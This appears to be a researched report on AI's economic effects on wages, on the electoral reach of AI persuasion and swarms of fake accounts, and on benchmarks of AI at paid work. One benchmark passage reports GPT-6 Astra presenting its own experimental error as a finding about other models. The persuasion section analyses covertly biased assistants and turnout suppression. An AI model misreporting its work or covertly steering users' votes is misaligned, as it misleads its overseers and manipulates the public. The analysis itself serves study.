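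AI can raise productivity across the economy and still leave some workers worse off, depending on which of their tasks it takes over. Autor and Thompson tested their explanation of why accounting and inventory clerks fared differently on 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured the expertise a task requires by how specialised the words in its description were. This measure is indirect, since some hard tasks can be described in simple words. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18% and its employment tended to fall.

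The same task can require expertise in one job and not in another. AI that writes basic code relieves senior engineers of their simplest work, but it takes over junior engineers' most skilled work. Autor and Thompson expect pay to rise for senior engineers and fall for entry-level ones. They think more people may also enter the field because it demands less technical skill.

AI can also make a task easier without taking it over. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, call this "simplification" and include it in a model in which workers change occupations and learn on the job. They estimated the model using a survey that has followed Americans' careers since 1979. In the model, moderate AI progress raises average wages by 28% and lowers the ratio of high to low wages by 24%, mainly because simplification lets less skilled workers compete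 for jobs that had been closed to them. Many of the occupations that gain the most workers also see the largest falls in relative pay.

These results assume that everyone adopts AI. When Althoff and Reichardt add the cost of adopting it, which is highest for less skilled workers, the rise in average wages shrinks from 28% to 0.3%. The fall in inequality shrinks less, from 24% to 15%. So the model gives some reason to expect a narrower wage gap, but very little to expect any particular rise in pay.

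### Why speed matters

The number of people out of work at any time depends on how many lose their jobs each year and how long each takes to find another. If AI displaces 2% of workers a year and each needs six months to find new work, about 1% are out of work because of AI. If it displaces 10% a year and each needs two years to retrain, the figure is about 20%. Faster automation increases job losses and also makes each job search longer, because more people are competing for the same openings.

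*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models displaced workers who have to search for jobs in other occupations. In its modest scenario, AI raises US unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point by 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Labour's share of national income falls from 60% to 45%, so total pay would rise only if GDP grew by more than a third.

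In the extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15% a year in 2030. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep growing explosively but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline.

Slow automation protects people who already have jobs better than it protects those looking for their first. If people work in an occupation for 40 years, about 2.5% of them retire each year, so a hiring freeze could shrink the occupation by about a quarter in a decade without layoffs. But young people also have an advantage, because they have not spent years acquiring expertise that AI makes worthless. If firms stop training beginners, Autor and Thompson think apprenticeships, simulators and schemes like medical residencies could give beginners experience instead. They expect such arrangements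 to spread if enough entry-level work disappears.

Experienced workers have more to lose. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, the gains from AI vary most among older workers, because only some of them have skills that remain useful. New kinds of work seldom help the people whose old work has gone. Autor and Thompson point out that factory workers who lost their jobs to automation rarely became programmers. In the Industrial Revolution, productivity rose for five decades before working-class living standards began to improve. A model that compares the economy before and after such a change can show a gain for workers even though many of them died before it came.

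### When AI can do nearly everything

In the results so far, people still have tasks that AI cannot do. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) studies what happens as those tasks run out. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do every task people can. The model ranks tasks by complexity, and machines can do every task below a level of complexity that keeps rising. Tasks combine through a CES function like the one above, but the supply of machines is now limited.

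Let K be the amount of work that all machines together could do and L the amount that all people could do. Human labour stays scarce, and earns more than a machine doing the same amount of work, as long as the share of tasks machines can do is below:

K / (K + L)

If machines could do as much work as the whole workforce, this threshold would be 50% of tasks. With ten times as much machine capacity, it would be 91%. Below the threshold, wages first rise with automation and then fall. The model's equations imply that, with machine capacity equal to the workforce's and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, wages peak at 46% above their original level when machines can do 29% of tasks, and return to that level at 50%. With ten times the machine capacity and an elasticity of 0.2, wages rise almost sevenfold until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% by the time the share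 reaches 91%.

Building more machines raises wages again because it makes human work relatively scarcer. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment. With the values used in their simulations, wages keep growing in the long run as long as some tasks always remain too complex for machines and machines take over less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year. Wages grow fastest when that rate is 9%. The rate is 1% in the paper's "business-as-usual" scenario, which roughly matches the past century.

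If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines eventually do them all and wages collapse however much is invested. A person then earns only what a machine earns for the same work, which in the simulations is about 36% of the starting wage. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, AI automates many tasks quickly but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages also collapse in that scenario, but they start to recover around the ninth year as investment catches up.

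### Would people still have a comparative advantage?

Even if AI is better than people at everything, limited computing power can protect their wages, but only while it stays scarce. A common objection to pessimism about jobs and pay relies on this idea from trade theory: computing power should be used where it is worth most, which leaves other work for people. Suppose an hour on an AI server can produce either software worth $50 or answers to customers' calls worth $20, and a person can answer the same calls in an hour. While servers are scarce, companies use them for software, and the person earns $20. As more servers are added, an extra hour of software becomes worth less. Once it is worth under $20, companies start using some servers to answer calls. If server time eventually costs $3 an hour, the person can earn no more than $3 for the same work.

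Comparative advantage can guarantee people something to do, but not a good wage. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out the long-run result by distinguishing "bottleneck" work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which it can grow without. If any type of bottleneck work were left entirely to people, their fixed number would limit growth, so as computing power grows, AI ends up doing some of every type. Wages then equal the cost of the computing needed to replace the worker. Some supplementary work may be left entirely to people, but it pays less than the computing needed to replace them would cost, since otherwise AI would do it too. Labour's share of income falls to zero, though wages need not.

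Restrepo nevertheless concludes that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. Otherwise, some of them could set up a zone without AGI, produce as they used to and earn their old wages. The argument fails if production also needs land, energy or minerals, because people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Restrepo expects the resulting losses to be limited, partly because AGI would expand the supply of such resources. But when Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that receives 10% of income to their business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about ten years and human labour stops being scarce after 25.

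The two models differ less on wages than their conclusions suggest. Restrepo compares wages under AGI with wages in an economy with no computing. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, too, the wage after full automation is the same as before any automation. But their simulations start with machines already doing 61% of tasks, which has made human work much more valuable than it would be without them. Full automation could therefore leave workers far poorer than they are today, even if they were no worse off than in a world without machines.

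### The assumption that decides the outcome

The future of wages depends mainly on whether the economy will always need some work that AI cannot do affordably. If so, that work can support rising pay for everyone able to move into it, as long as investment keeps up with automation. If AI can affordably do all the work the economy needs, wages could collapse, because the cost of using AI instead would limit what people are paid, however productive the economy becomes.

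New jobs may not make up for those lost to automation. Korinek and Suh argue that a new job usually recombines basic abilities that people already had. Writing prompts for AI, for instance, involves deciding what is wanted, reading the result and judging whether to try again. An AI that had mastered all the basic abilities could do a new job as soon as it appeared. Autor and Thompson are more open to the possibility that AI, like earlier technologies, will create kinds of work for people that nobody can yet imagine, but they also take seriously a future in which human labour is no longer scarce.

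People may keep some jobs because others prefer to have a human do them. Restrepo doubts that this preference would survive everywhere, and asks whether parents would turn down far better treatment for a sick child because it lacked a human touch. Korinek and Suh consider jobs that a society reserves for people even though machines could do them, such as judge and priest. With enough such jobs, wages in their model keep growing even after full automation becomes technically possible. Slowing automation can also raise wages, but the economy then loses a growing share of the output it could have had.

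## How much persuasion it takes to move a public

The effect of AI persuasion on an election depends on how many voters it reaches, how much it changes how they plan to vote, how much of that change lasts until election day, and how much of it the other side's messages undo.

### From conversations to an election result

Let R be reach, the share of voters who receive a message. Let E be the persuasive effect on those voters in points, P the persistence of that effect until election day, and C the shift that opposing messages cause in the other direction. The net shift in vote share is:

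R × E × P − C

Suppose a campaign's chatbot talks to 10% of voters and raises its candidate's vote share among them by 3 points. If 40% of that effect lasts until election day and the other side does nothing, the candidate gains 0.12 points overall (0.1 × 3 × 0.4). In a state where five million people vote, that is 6,000 votes.

Those 6,000 votes could overturn a lead of nearly 12,000, because each voter who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. Some elections have been that close.

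| Contest | Winner's lead in votes | Share of voters who would have had to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, US president, 2000 | 537 | 0.005% |
| Michigan, US president, 2016 | 10,704 | 0.11% |
| Georgia, US president, 2020 | 11,779 | 0.12% |
| Pennsylvania, US president, 2016 | 44,292 | 0.36% |
| Wisconsin, US president, 2016 | 22,748 | 0.38% |
| UK referendum on leaving the EU, 2016 | 1,269,501 | 1.9% |

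A shift of 0.12 percentage points from the winner to the runner-up would have reversed the presidential results in Florida in 2000, Michigan in 2016 and Georgia in 2020. Only the Florida reversal would have changed who became president, because the 2016 winner didn't need Michigan and the 2020 winner didn't need Georgia.

If half of all voters used an AI assistant with a slight lean that changed its users' vote by a lasting 1 point, the overall vote would shift by 0.5 points. That would have reversed the results in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in 2016 and made Hillary Clinton president, but it would not have come close to reversing the UK referendum. The assistant would be slightly less persuasive than the campaign's chatbot, whose effect was still 1.2 points on election day, but it would move about four times as many votes because it would reach five times as many people.

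These calculations assume that the people a persuader reaches are average voters. In practice, the people who raise politics with a chatbot are likely to be the most engaged. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) notes that such people's attitudes tend to be the hardest to change. The true shift would then be smaller, though it could be larger if the people who change their minds go on to persuade their friends.

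### Reach, opposition and skill

Doubling reach has the same effect in the formula as doubling skill, but reach has much more room to grow. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI moved opinion roughly one and a half times as far as elite debaters did. Fewer than 1% of people responded to Chen and colleagues' paid advertisement, whereas half of voters might use a popular assistant, so reach can differ by a factor of more than fifty.

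Chen and colleagues calculated that if 130 million American adults saw that advertisement, it would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. The number of votes equals 0.04% of the number of people who saw it. They estimated that chatbot persuasion costs $48 to $74 per vote, compared with $100 for video advertisements.

In their cost comparison, Chen and colleagues assumed that a chatbot would be as persuasive in real life as in their experiment, but that a video advertisement would keep only 1% of its experimental effect, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they surveyed. At the median estimate of 14%, video advertisements would cost about $7 per vote, far less than the chatbot. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that AI would win votes more cheaply for a campaign that has to recruit its own listeners.

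The opposition a campaign faces can matter as much as how persuasive its AI is. Suppose two rival campaigns each reach 10% of voters, and 40% of each effect persists. If one campaign's AI moves people 3 points and the other's moves them 2, the first campaign gains only 0.04 points across all voters (0.12 − 0.08). An unopposed campaign with the same reach would gain just as much with an AI that moved people 1 point. Campaigns can usually buy the same technology as their rivals, so their efforts tend to cancel. If a dominant assistant leans toward one side, nothing offsets its effect unless rival assistants lean the other way.

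No single persuasiveness score can serve as the causal threshold for mass persuasion, because an AI no more convincing than a human canvasser could change an election result if enough people used it and nothing opposed it.

### The persuasion rate

A raw effect on votes is hard to compare between studies, because it depends on how many people received the message and how many already agreed with it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a survey of field evidence, adjust for both by using the persuasion rate. This is the percentage of people who change their behaviour, among those who receive a message and would not otherwise have done what it urges:

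f = 100 × (y<sub>T</sub> − y<sub>C</sub>) / (e<sub>T</sub> − e<sub>C</sub>) × 1 / (1 − y<sub>0</sub>)

Here y<sub>T</sub> and y<sub>C</sub> are the shares of the treatment and control groups who do what the message urges, e<sub>T</sub> and e<sub>C</sub> are the shares who receive it, and y<sub>0</sub> is the share who would do it without any message.

In their example, a small rise in turnout can reflect a high persuasion rate. A campaign sends out mailers urging people to vote, and turnout rises by 1 percentage point. If only 10% of the target group received a mailer, and 80% would have voted anyway, the mailers persuaded half of the people they could have persuaded, which is a persuasion rate of 50% (100 × 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2)).

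The same adjustment explains some large differences between media. The arrival of Fox News on local cable raised the Republican share of the 2000 presidential vote by about half a point. In Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, the independent channel NTV moved vote share by 2.2 points. The persuasion rates were nearly the same, at 11.6% for Fox News and 10.2% for NTV. The effects on votes differed mainly because the channels had audiences of different sizes.

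If half of voters use an assistant and half of those users already support the candidate it favours, the same formula implies that a persuasion rate of only about 2% would shift the vote by 0.5 points. At Fox's rate, the shift would be nearly 3 points, enough to have reversed the UK referendum. However, Fox viewers choose to watch hours of political coverage, whereas most conversations with an assistant have nothing to do with politics. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* also shows that the usual formula often overstates the true rate, so 3 points is probably a high estimate.

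### Why campaigns persuade so few voters

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing randomised field experiments with nine of their own. The experiments covered mail, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertising. In the existing experiments, contact during the last two months of a general election moved votes by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55), or about one voter in 800. At that rate, a campaign that contacted 10% of an electorate of five million would gain about 650 votes. The average effect in the nine new experiments was zero.

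Kalla and Broockman give two reasons for this. By the last weeks of a campaign, voters have already learned from the news most of what a canvasser could tell them, and have retained what they care to remember. Most people also choose a candidate by party label. Americans' views on issues now line up closely with their party, so a new fact about a candidate seldom gives them a reason to vote for the other party.

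The exceptions fit this explanation. Ballot measures carry no party label, and contact moved votes on them by about 3 points. Contact more than two months before a general election moved opinion by about 2 points when researchers measured it straight away, though the estimate was imprecise. In the few studies with a later measurement, the effect had disappeared.

Opposing messages do not explain the result. Voters were contacted at random and opponents did not know which ones, so they could not have cancelled the effect only in the contacted group. Inattention does not explain it either, at least where canvassers spoke to voters face to face. In the formula, E × P was close to zero even before subtracting C.

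The campaign group Working America did better by learning whom to talk to. Early in the 2016 campaign, it ran experiments to find out which kinds of voter responded to its canvassers, then concentrated on them. In one state this produced an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations, according to Kalla and Broockman's *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017). The method worked only in some elections and took a lot of money and expertise. AI could reduce the need for both by running many more trials.

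The obstacles Kalla and Broockman describe come mostly from voters, so a more eloquent persuader would face them too. These obstacles should be weaker in referendums, in party primaries and in countries where few people are loyal to a party. None of the 49 experiments tested a source that voters consult every day for months.

### Influence without better arguments

People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, so a persuader can fake agreement instead of arguing. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

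- keep lasting identities and memories
- pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content
- adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond
- need little human oversight
- can operate across platforms

Older networks of fake accounts relied on repetition and fixed schedules, so investigators could find them by looking for accounts that behaved alike. A swarm could give each community its own personas, which would express the same view in local terms. Readers would then see what looked like widespread agreement among unconnected people.

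An operator who runs many accounts can persuade people without giving a good argument, by making one source look like many. Suppose someone with no opinion on a claim sees five strangers endorse it, and assumes that each stranger is right about such things 60% of the time. If the five made up their minds independently, their agreement would justify raising confidence in the claim from 50% to 88%. But if one operator runs all five accounts and would have endorsed the claim whether or not it was true, their agreement justifies no change.

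There is little evidence that swarms of AI-run accounts would change votes. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian state-backed operation, ran fake accounts on Twitter. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes the limits of cost and speed that held back such human-run operations. But cheaper accounts alone would not reach the other 99% of users. A swarm would also have to map social networks and win followers in communities that had never sought it out. Schroeder and colleagues say the resulting harms depend on how platforms rank and moderate content.

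Posting more messages does not by itself help a persuader unless it raises their share of what people see. An operator who posts 100 of the 10,000 messages on a topic supplies 1% of them. With AI, the operator could post 1,000 and supply about 9%, but that share would fall once rivals did the same. Volume should matter most where people have little other information, as in an obscure local race. It could also work indirectly, through language models. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that language models will be trained on them. If this worked, the operator could reach an AI assistant's users without owning the assistant.

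A persuader can also discourage the other side from voting. Keeping an opponent's supporter at home closes the gap by one vote, half as much as converting that person, but it requires no argument about the candidates, and a false polling date may be enough. In 2024, up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters received calls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. If a candidate leads by 12,000 votes and has 2.5 million supporters, an operator who reached 250,000 of them could erase the lead by keeping 5% of those people at home. The messages would have to go mainly to one side's supporters, or their effects would cancel out.

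Turnout can be easier to change than party choice. DellaVigna and Gentzkow report a persuasion rate of 15.6% for canvassers who urged people in New Haven to vote in 1998, but only 1% for mailers. They expect turnout to be harder to move in presidential elections. A new medium can also lower turnout without anyone intending it. The spread of television in the 1950s reduced turnout in US congressional elections by about 2 points a decade, largely because people gave up local newspapers and knew less about local politics. Chatbots could have a similar effect if they replace local news without providing the same coverage.

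A trusted assistant has a different advantage because its users come back every day and ask it for answers. It could favour one side by choosing which facts to mention. The size of this influence is uncertain. When Velez and colleagues had a chatbot covertly argue about universal basic income for eight weeks, support shifted by an estimated 1 point, with a confidence interval that included zero. They chose the issue partly because few people hold firm views on it, so an assistant that favoured a candidate might shift opinion less. But the effect could also be larger, because they deliberately kept the chatbot's advocacy mild and people may use the same assistant for years.

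### The limits of attention

Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic Yet* that the main bottleneck for political messages is attention. AI content can sway a voter only if someone produces it and the voter sees it and finds it persuasive. AI makes production easier, but it was already easy, since anyone can put a false caption on an old photograph. Voters have limited time, campaigns already flood them with messages, and most people get their news from a few sources they trust. The people who consume the most misinformation usually seek it out, and they already have plenty.

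Improving the quality of content also adds little persuasive power. A blurry video from the BBC will convince more people than a flawless one from a stranger, because viewers trust the BBC to have checked it. Simon and Altay doubt that friendship with a chatbot would change people's political views much either. Even long-term romantic partners seldom change each other's politics, and most couples who agree already did when they met.

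Buying attention does not solve the problem either. Simon and Altay cite a campaign that showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. Scarce attention is therefore only part of the explanation.

The attention argument applies well to fake accounts, fake news sites and campaign chatbots, which must all compete for an audience. It applies less well to assistants that people choose to open. Hendrix (2026) notes in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that millions of people now use chatbots to look up election information. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) analysed 4.3 million public conversations with chatbots and found political content in 3.9% of them. Most of the political requests were practical, such as requests for information or help drafting a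 text. Someone who asks an assistant to explain a ballot measure is already giving it the attention that a campaign would have to buy, and votes on ballot measures are among the easiest to change through persuasion.

A small share of conversations can involve a large share of users. Velez and colleagues cite figures showing that about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026. If those conversations were spread evenly across users, someone who used Claude ten times a week for ten weeks would have a 40% chance of having at least one. The real share of such users who have one is probably lower, because people who follow politics will account for many of these conversations.

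Requests for a voting recommendation were much rarer, at about 0.01% of conversations. By the same calculation, about 1% of users would ask for one over the ten weeks. If half of voters used an assistant this much, and a biased answer swung a fifth of those who asked, the overall shift would be 0.1 points. That is nearly as large as the shift in the first example, where the campaign chatbot talked to 10% of the electorate.

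Simon and Altay expect that a company that biased its own assistant would be found out and face a public backlash. The eight-week experiment offers some support for this, since users rated the covertly persuasive chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A slight lean in answers to questions users already ask would be harder to notice than an assistant that raised politics more often or argued harder, but auditors could look for such a lean by repeatedly asking the same questions and comparing the answers over time.

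## Tests of AI on paid work

Researchers estimate how often AI succeeds at paid work by giving it tasks that professionals do for a living and grading the results. In 2026 the best models matched or beat professionals on 74% of the tasks in one test, but produced acceptable work on 15.8% of the projects in another. The tests differ in the kind of work, the tools the AI has and what the graders count as success.

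### Professional tasks with blind judges

GDPval, the OpenAI test behind the earlier break-even rate of about 24%, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP and, in each, picked the mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a quote for a customer from a spreadsheet of prices. The AI gets the request and the files in a single prompt and returns a finished document. An expert in the same occupation compares this with a professional's version without knowing which is which. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average.

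Claude Opus 4.1, the best model when OpenAI published the test in September 2025, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons with professionals' work on a subset of 220 tasks. By February 2026 the best score was 74%, according to Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.2 Pro reached this score with 60% wins and 14% ties, so judges preferred its work more than twice as often as they preferred the professional's (26%). Two equally good professionals with the same share of ties would each win 43%, so a score of 57% would mean parity. Epoch AI charts wins alone by default, so the same result can appear as 60%.

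These percentages are relative to one professional's attempt, so a document that loses may still be good enough to use. The judge may have missed an error in a document that wins. Two experts who compared the same pair of documents reached the same verdict 71% of the time. The blinding was also imperfect, since models have recognisable stylistic habits and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

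Some later results on GDPval's tasks come as Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess, and these cannot show whether AI has reached human level. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists a version called GDPval-AA. As Brand and Burnham describe it, a language model compares the work of different AI models on the public tasks, and no human work enters the comparison. If one model's rating is *d* points above another's, its expected share of wins is:

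1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

A model rated 100 points above another is expected to win about 64% of their comparisons. Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 500 points to every model would not change the predicted win rates. The ratings would look the same whether a model gained 300 points while still worse than professionals or after overtaking them. Evaluators can place human performance on the scale only by including human work among the competitors.

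### Freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI developed the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on 240 projects that freelancers had completed on the platform Upwork. Judges compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. The main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects that pass. The index also includes Elo ratings, with human work fixed at 1,000 points.

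Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that its average project took a freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less. One client wants a 3D model and realistic images of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Another supplies a voiceover and wants a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The index excludes physical work, work that requires talking to the client, and work whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

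When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. The best published score had risen to 4.2% by February 2026. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. The developers had first posted the top score as 16.1%, and the newsletter Import AI (2026) repeated that figure. The correction is much smaller than the sampling error, which is about 5 percentage points either way for a score of 15.8% on 240 projects. Even with that margin, Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is unlikely to be luck.

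Part of the rise since 2025 may come from improvements to the agents' setup. In the original runs, agents had an hour and a $30 budget for each project, and little of the software they needed. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to use. A second agent also reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. More time and software did little by themselves, since Opus 4.5 scored only 3.75% after an earlier round of such improvements. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had similar tools and time in July, so most of the gap between their scores is probably due to differences between the models.

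Scale Labs sorted the failures of the early agents into four overlapping types. In 45.6% of failed projects, the work was poor, often childlike. In 35.7% it was incomplete, for example a video that stopped too soon. Another 17.6% had corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files, and 14.8% had inconsistencies, such as a house that changed shape between two views. Newer models make better-looking work but still fail on close inspection. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture should have come from was malformed.

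Such faults are also hard for an automated judge to find. The Center for AI Safety built a judge from an AI agent that opens the files as a client would, and tuned it until its overall pass rate for four older models matched that of human judges. On two newer models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 6.25% and 8.33%. It overestimated the new models' success two- to threefold because it was weak at the same skills as the agents it graded, such as opening a 3D project and inspecting its geometry. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so an automated judge can help track progress, but an employer who used one to decide whether to accept work would accept a lot of bad work.

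### Office tasks

Automated grading works much better when the right answer is a short list of facts. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade office work, and the model agreed with human graders on 98.5% of the individual criteria they checked. Mercor, which runs a marketplace for expert workers, built the test with investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers.

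Teams of these professionals first spent five to ten days on invented client projects, writing emails, spreadsheets and reports. Each project left an average of 166 files. The teams then wrote 480 tasks that an AI agent can do only by finding the right material in those files. One legal task, for example, is to determine whether a data breach exposed personal data under EU law, using a folder that also holds another client's papers. A task takes a professional one to two hours and has about four criteria, all of which the agent must meet to pass.

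The best model passed 24% of tasks in January 2026. Brand and Burnham reported a best score of 30% in February, and by late September Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%. The September score is from a revised version of the test, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but several models from different companies now score above 65%. On a separate Mercor test of accounting work, the best model scored 61.8%.

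In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work in five areas: designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, studying data centres and designing research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the criteria they would apply to a colleague.

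*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these criteria on average. Every piece of work would still have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of runs produced nothing. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about those models' abilities, which a reader without the underlying data could easily have believed.

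In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the standard for employees, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

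### A whole working day

A worker also has to handle several tasks at once, notice new ones and follow the employer's rules. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test of these abilities in 56 simulated companies. In each, an agent works a nine-hour day with nine workplace systems, a 29-document handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. It answers routine requests while working on a project that involves several departments, and new demands can arrive during the day. The agent passes only if it does everything required and nothing prohibited.

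Fable 5.2 passed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models passed fewer than 20%. The wide spread suggests that handling a whole day is a newer ability than doing a single task. People forget things at work too, so Fable 5.2's score is probably closer to a human worker's than to a perfect one.

Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* reports an experiment in which three earlier agent systems completed 16.7% of their tasks when given 12 at once and 8.7% when given 46. Tests that set one task at a time would not measure this decline.

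Simulated colleagues may be easier to work with than real ones. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a study that compares 21 tests that use simulated people, notes that ORGWorld's colleagues follow scripts written by its developers. The scripts keep some runs from being harder than others because a colleague behaved differently. But a real colleague may forget what they promised, describe the problem wrongly or, because a manager wants it, ask for something the handbook forbids.

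### Are longer tasks harder for AI?

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's ability by its time horizon. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, on mostly software tasks. The measure works if the success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer, because the 50% point is then well defined.

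In the "rising tide" study by Mertens and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, success fell much more gently, by about 6.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in task length. Murray reports in *How will AI automation hit* that the best models' success on tasks that take a person 1.5 hours rose from 60% to over 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. If success fell at the same rate at every length, a gain from 60% to 70% would raise the time horizon from about 49 hours to about 1,600. Those horizons are extrapolations, but they show that a large increase in time horizon and a modest increase in success can describe the same progress.

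On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that AI models succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that had taken freelancers longer. Models could not transcribe music or test a real-time video game, which a skilled person does quickly, but in minutes they finished some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours. This result is limited by the models' low scores, because a model that fails most short projects cannot do much worse on long ones.

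These results probably differ because errors compound across the many dependent steps of a long software task. A long multimedia project may instead take a person 60 hours because it has many details to adjust by hand, which software can sometimes do quickly. In the rising-tide study, the AI only had to produce a text from information in the prompt, and the lowest passing standard was "minimally sufficient", so much less could go wrong than in a program that must run.

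A time horizon measured on software therefore should not be used to forecast AI performance in other occupations. Murray reports that the failure rate in the rising-tide study halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that pace, models would complete most text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. Near-perfect work would take several more years. Mertens and colleagues treat this projection as an upper bound because it assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent pace.

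### Why the scores differ so widely

| Test | What the AI receives | What the score counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | One request and the files it needs | Work at least as good as a professional's | 74% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | A client's brief and input files | Projects a client would accept as at least as good as a freelancer's | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | A request and a project's worth of files | Tasks that meet every criterion | 75.5% (September 2026, revised test) |
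| Epoch's own work | A new employee's context and accounts | Criteria met, averaged over tasks | 82% (November 2026) |
| ORGWorld | A simulated company for a day | Days with all duties done and no rule broken | 69.6% (December 2026) |

A score can depend more on what graders count than on how good the work is. In October, the leading models in Epoch's test scored 65% because graders gave credit for each criterion met. The same output would have scored zero if they had counted only finished work that needed no revision. APEX-Agents reports both kinds of figure: in January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5% of criteria on average but met all the criteria on only 24% of tasks. The share of criteria met suggests how much of a draft a person could keep, though the unmet criteria may be the hardest to meet. Hong and colleagues found that models proposed promising research directions more easily than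 experiments that would work.

Much of the gap between scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index comes from the kind of output each test requires. Most GDPval deliverables are documents, spreadsheets and presentations. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects call for video, animation, music and technical drawings, and Brand and Burnham describe AI as generally weaker at these than at text. Each score is therefore a poor guide to how well AI does jobs with the other kind of output, such as animation for GDPval's 74% or paralegal work for the Remote Labor Index's 15.8%.

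Both tests also supply everything the worker needs and expect one finished answer. An employee often has to find out what the manager wants, learn which version of a file is current and ask again when something does not fit. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context. APEX-Agents is messier, with duplicate files and unrelated projects in the folders. But *WorkWorlds* (2026), which introduces a test that takes place in a simulated company, points out that APEX-Agents simulates a project rather than a company. Every task draws on the same material, regardless of the date or which employee the AI stands in for. A real analyst might not have access to a partner's files, or might be working from figures that somebody has since replaced.

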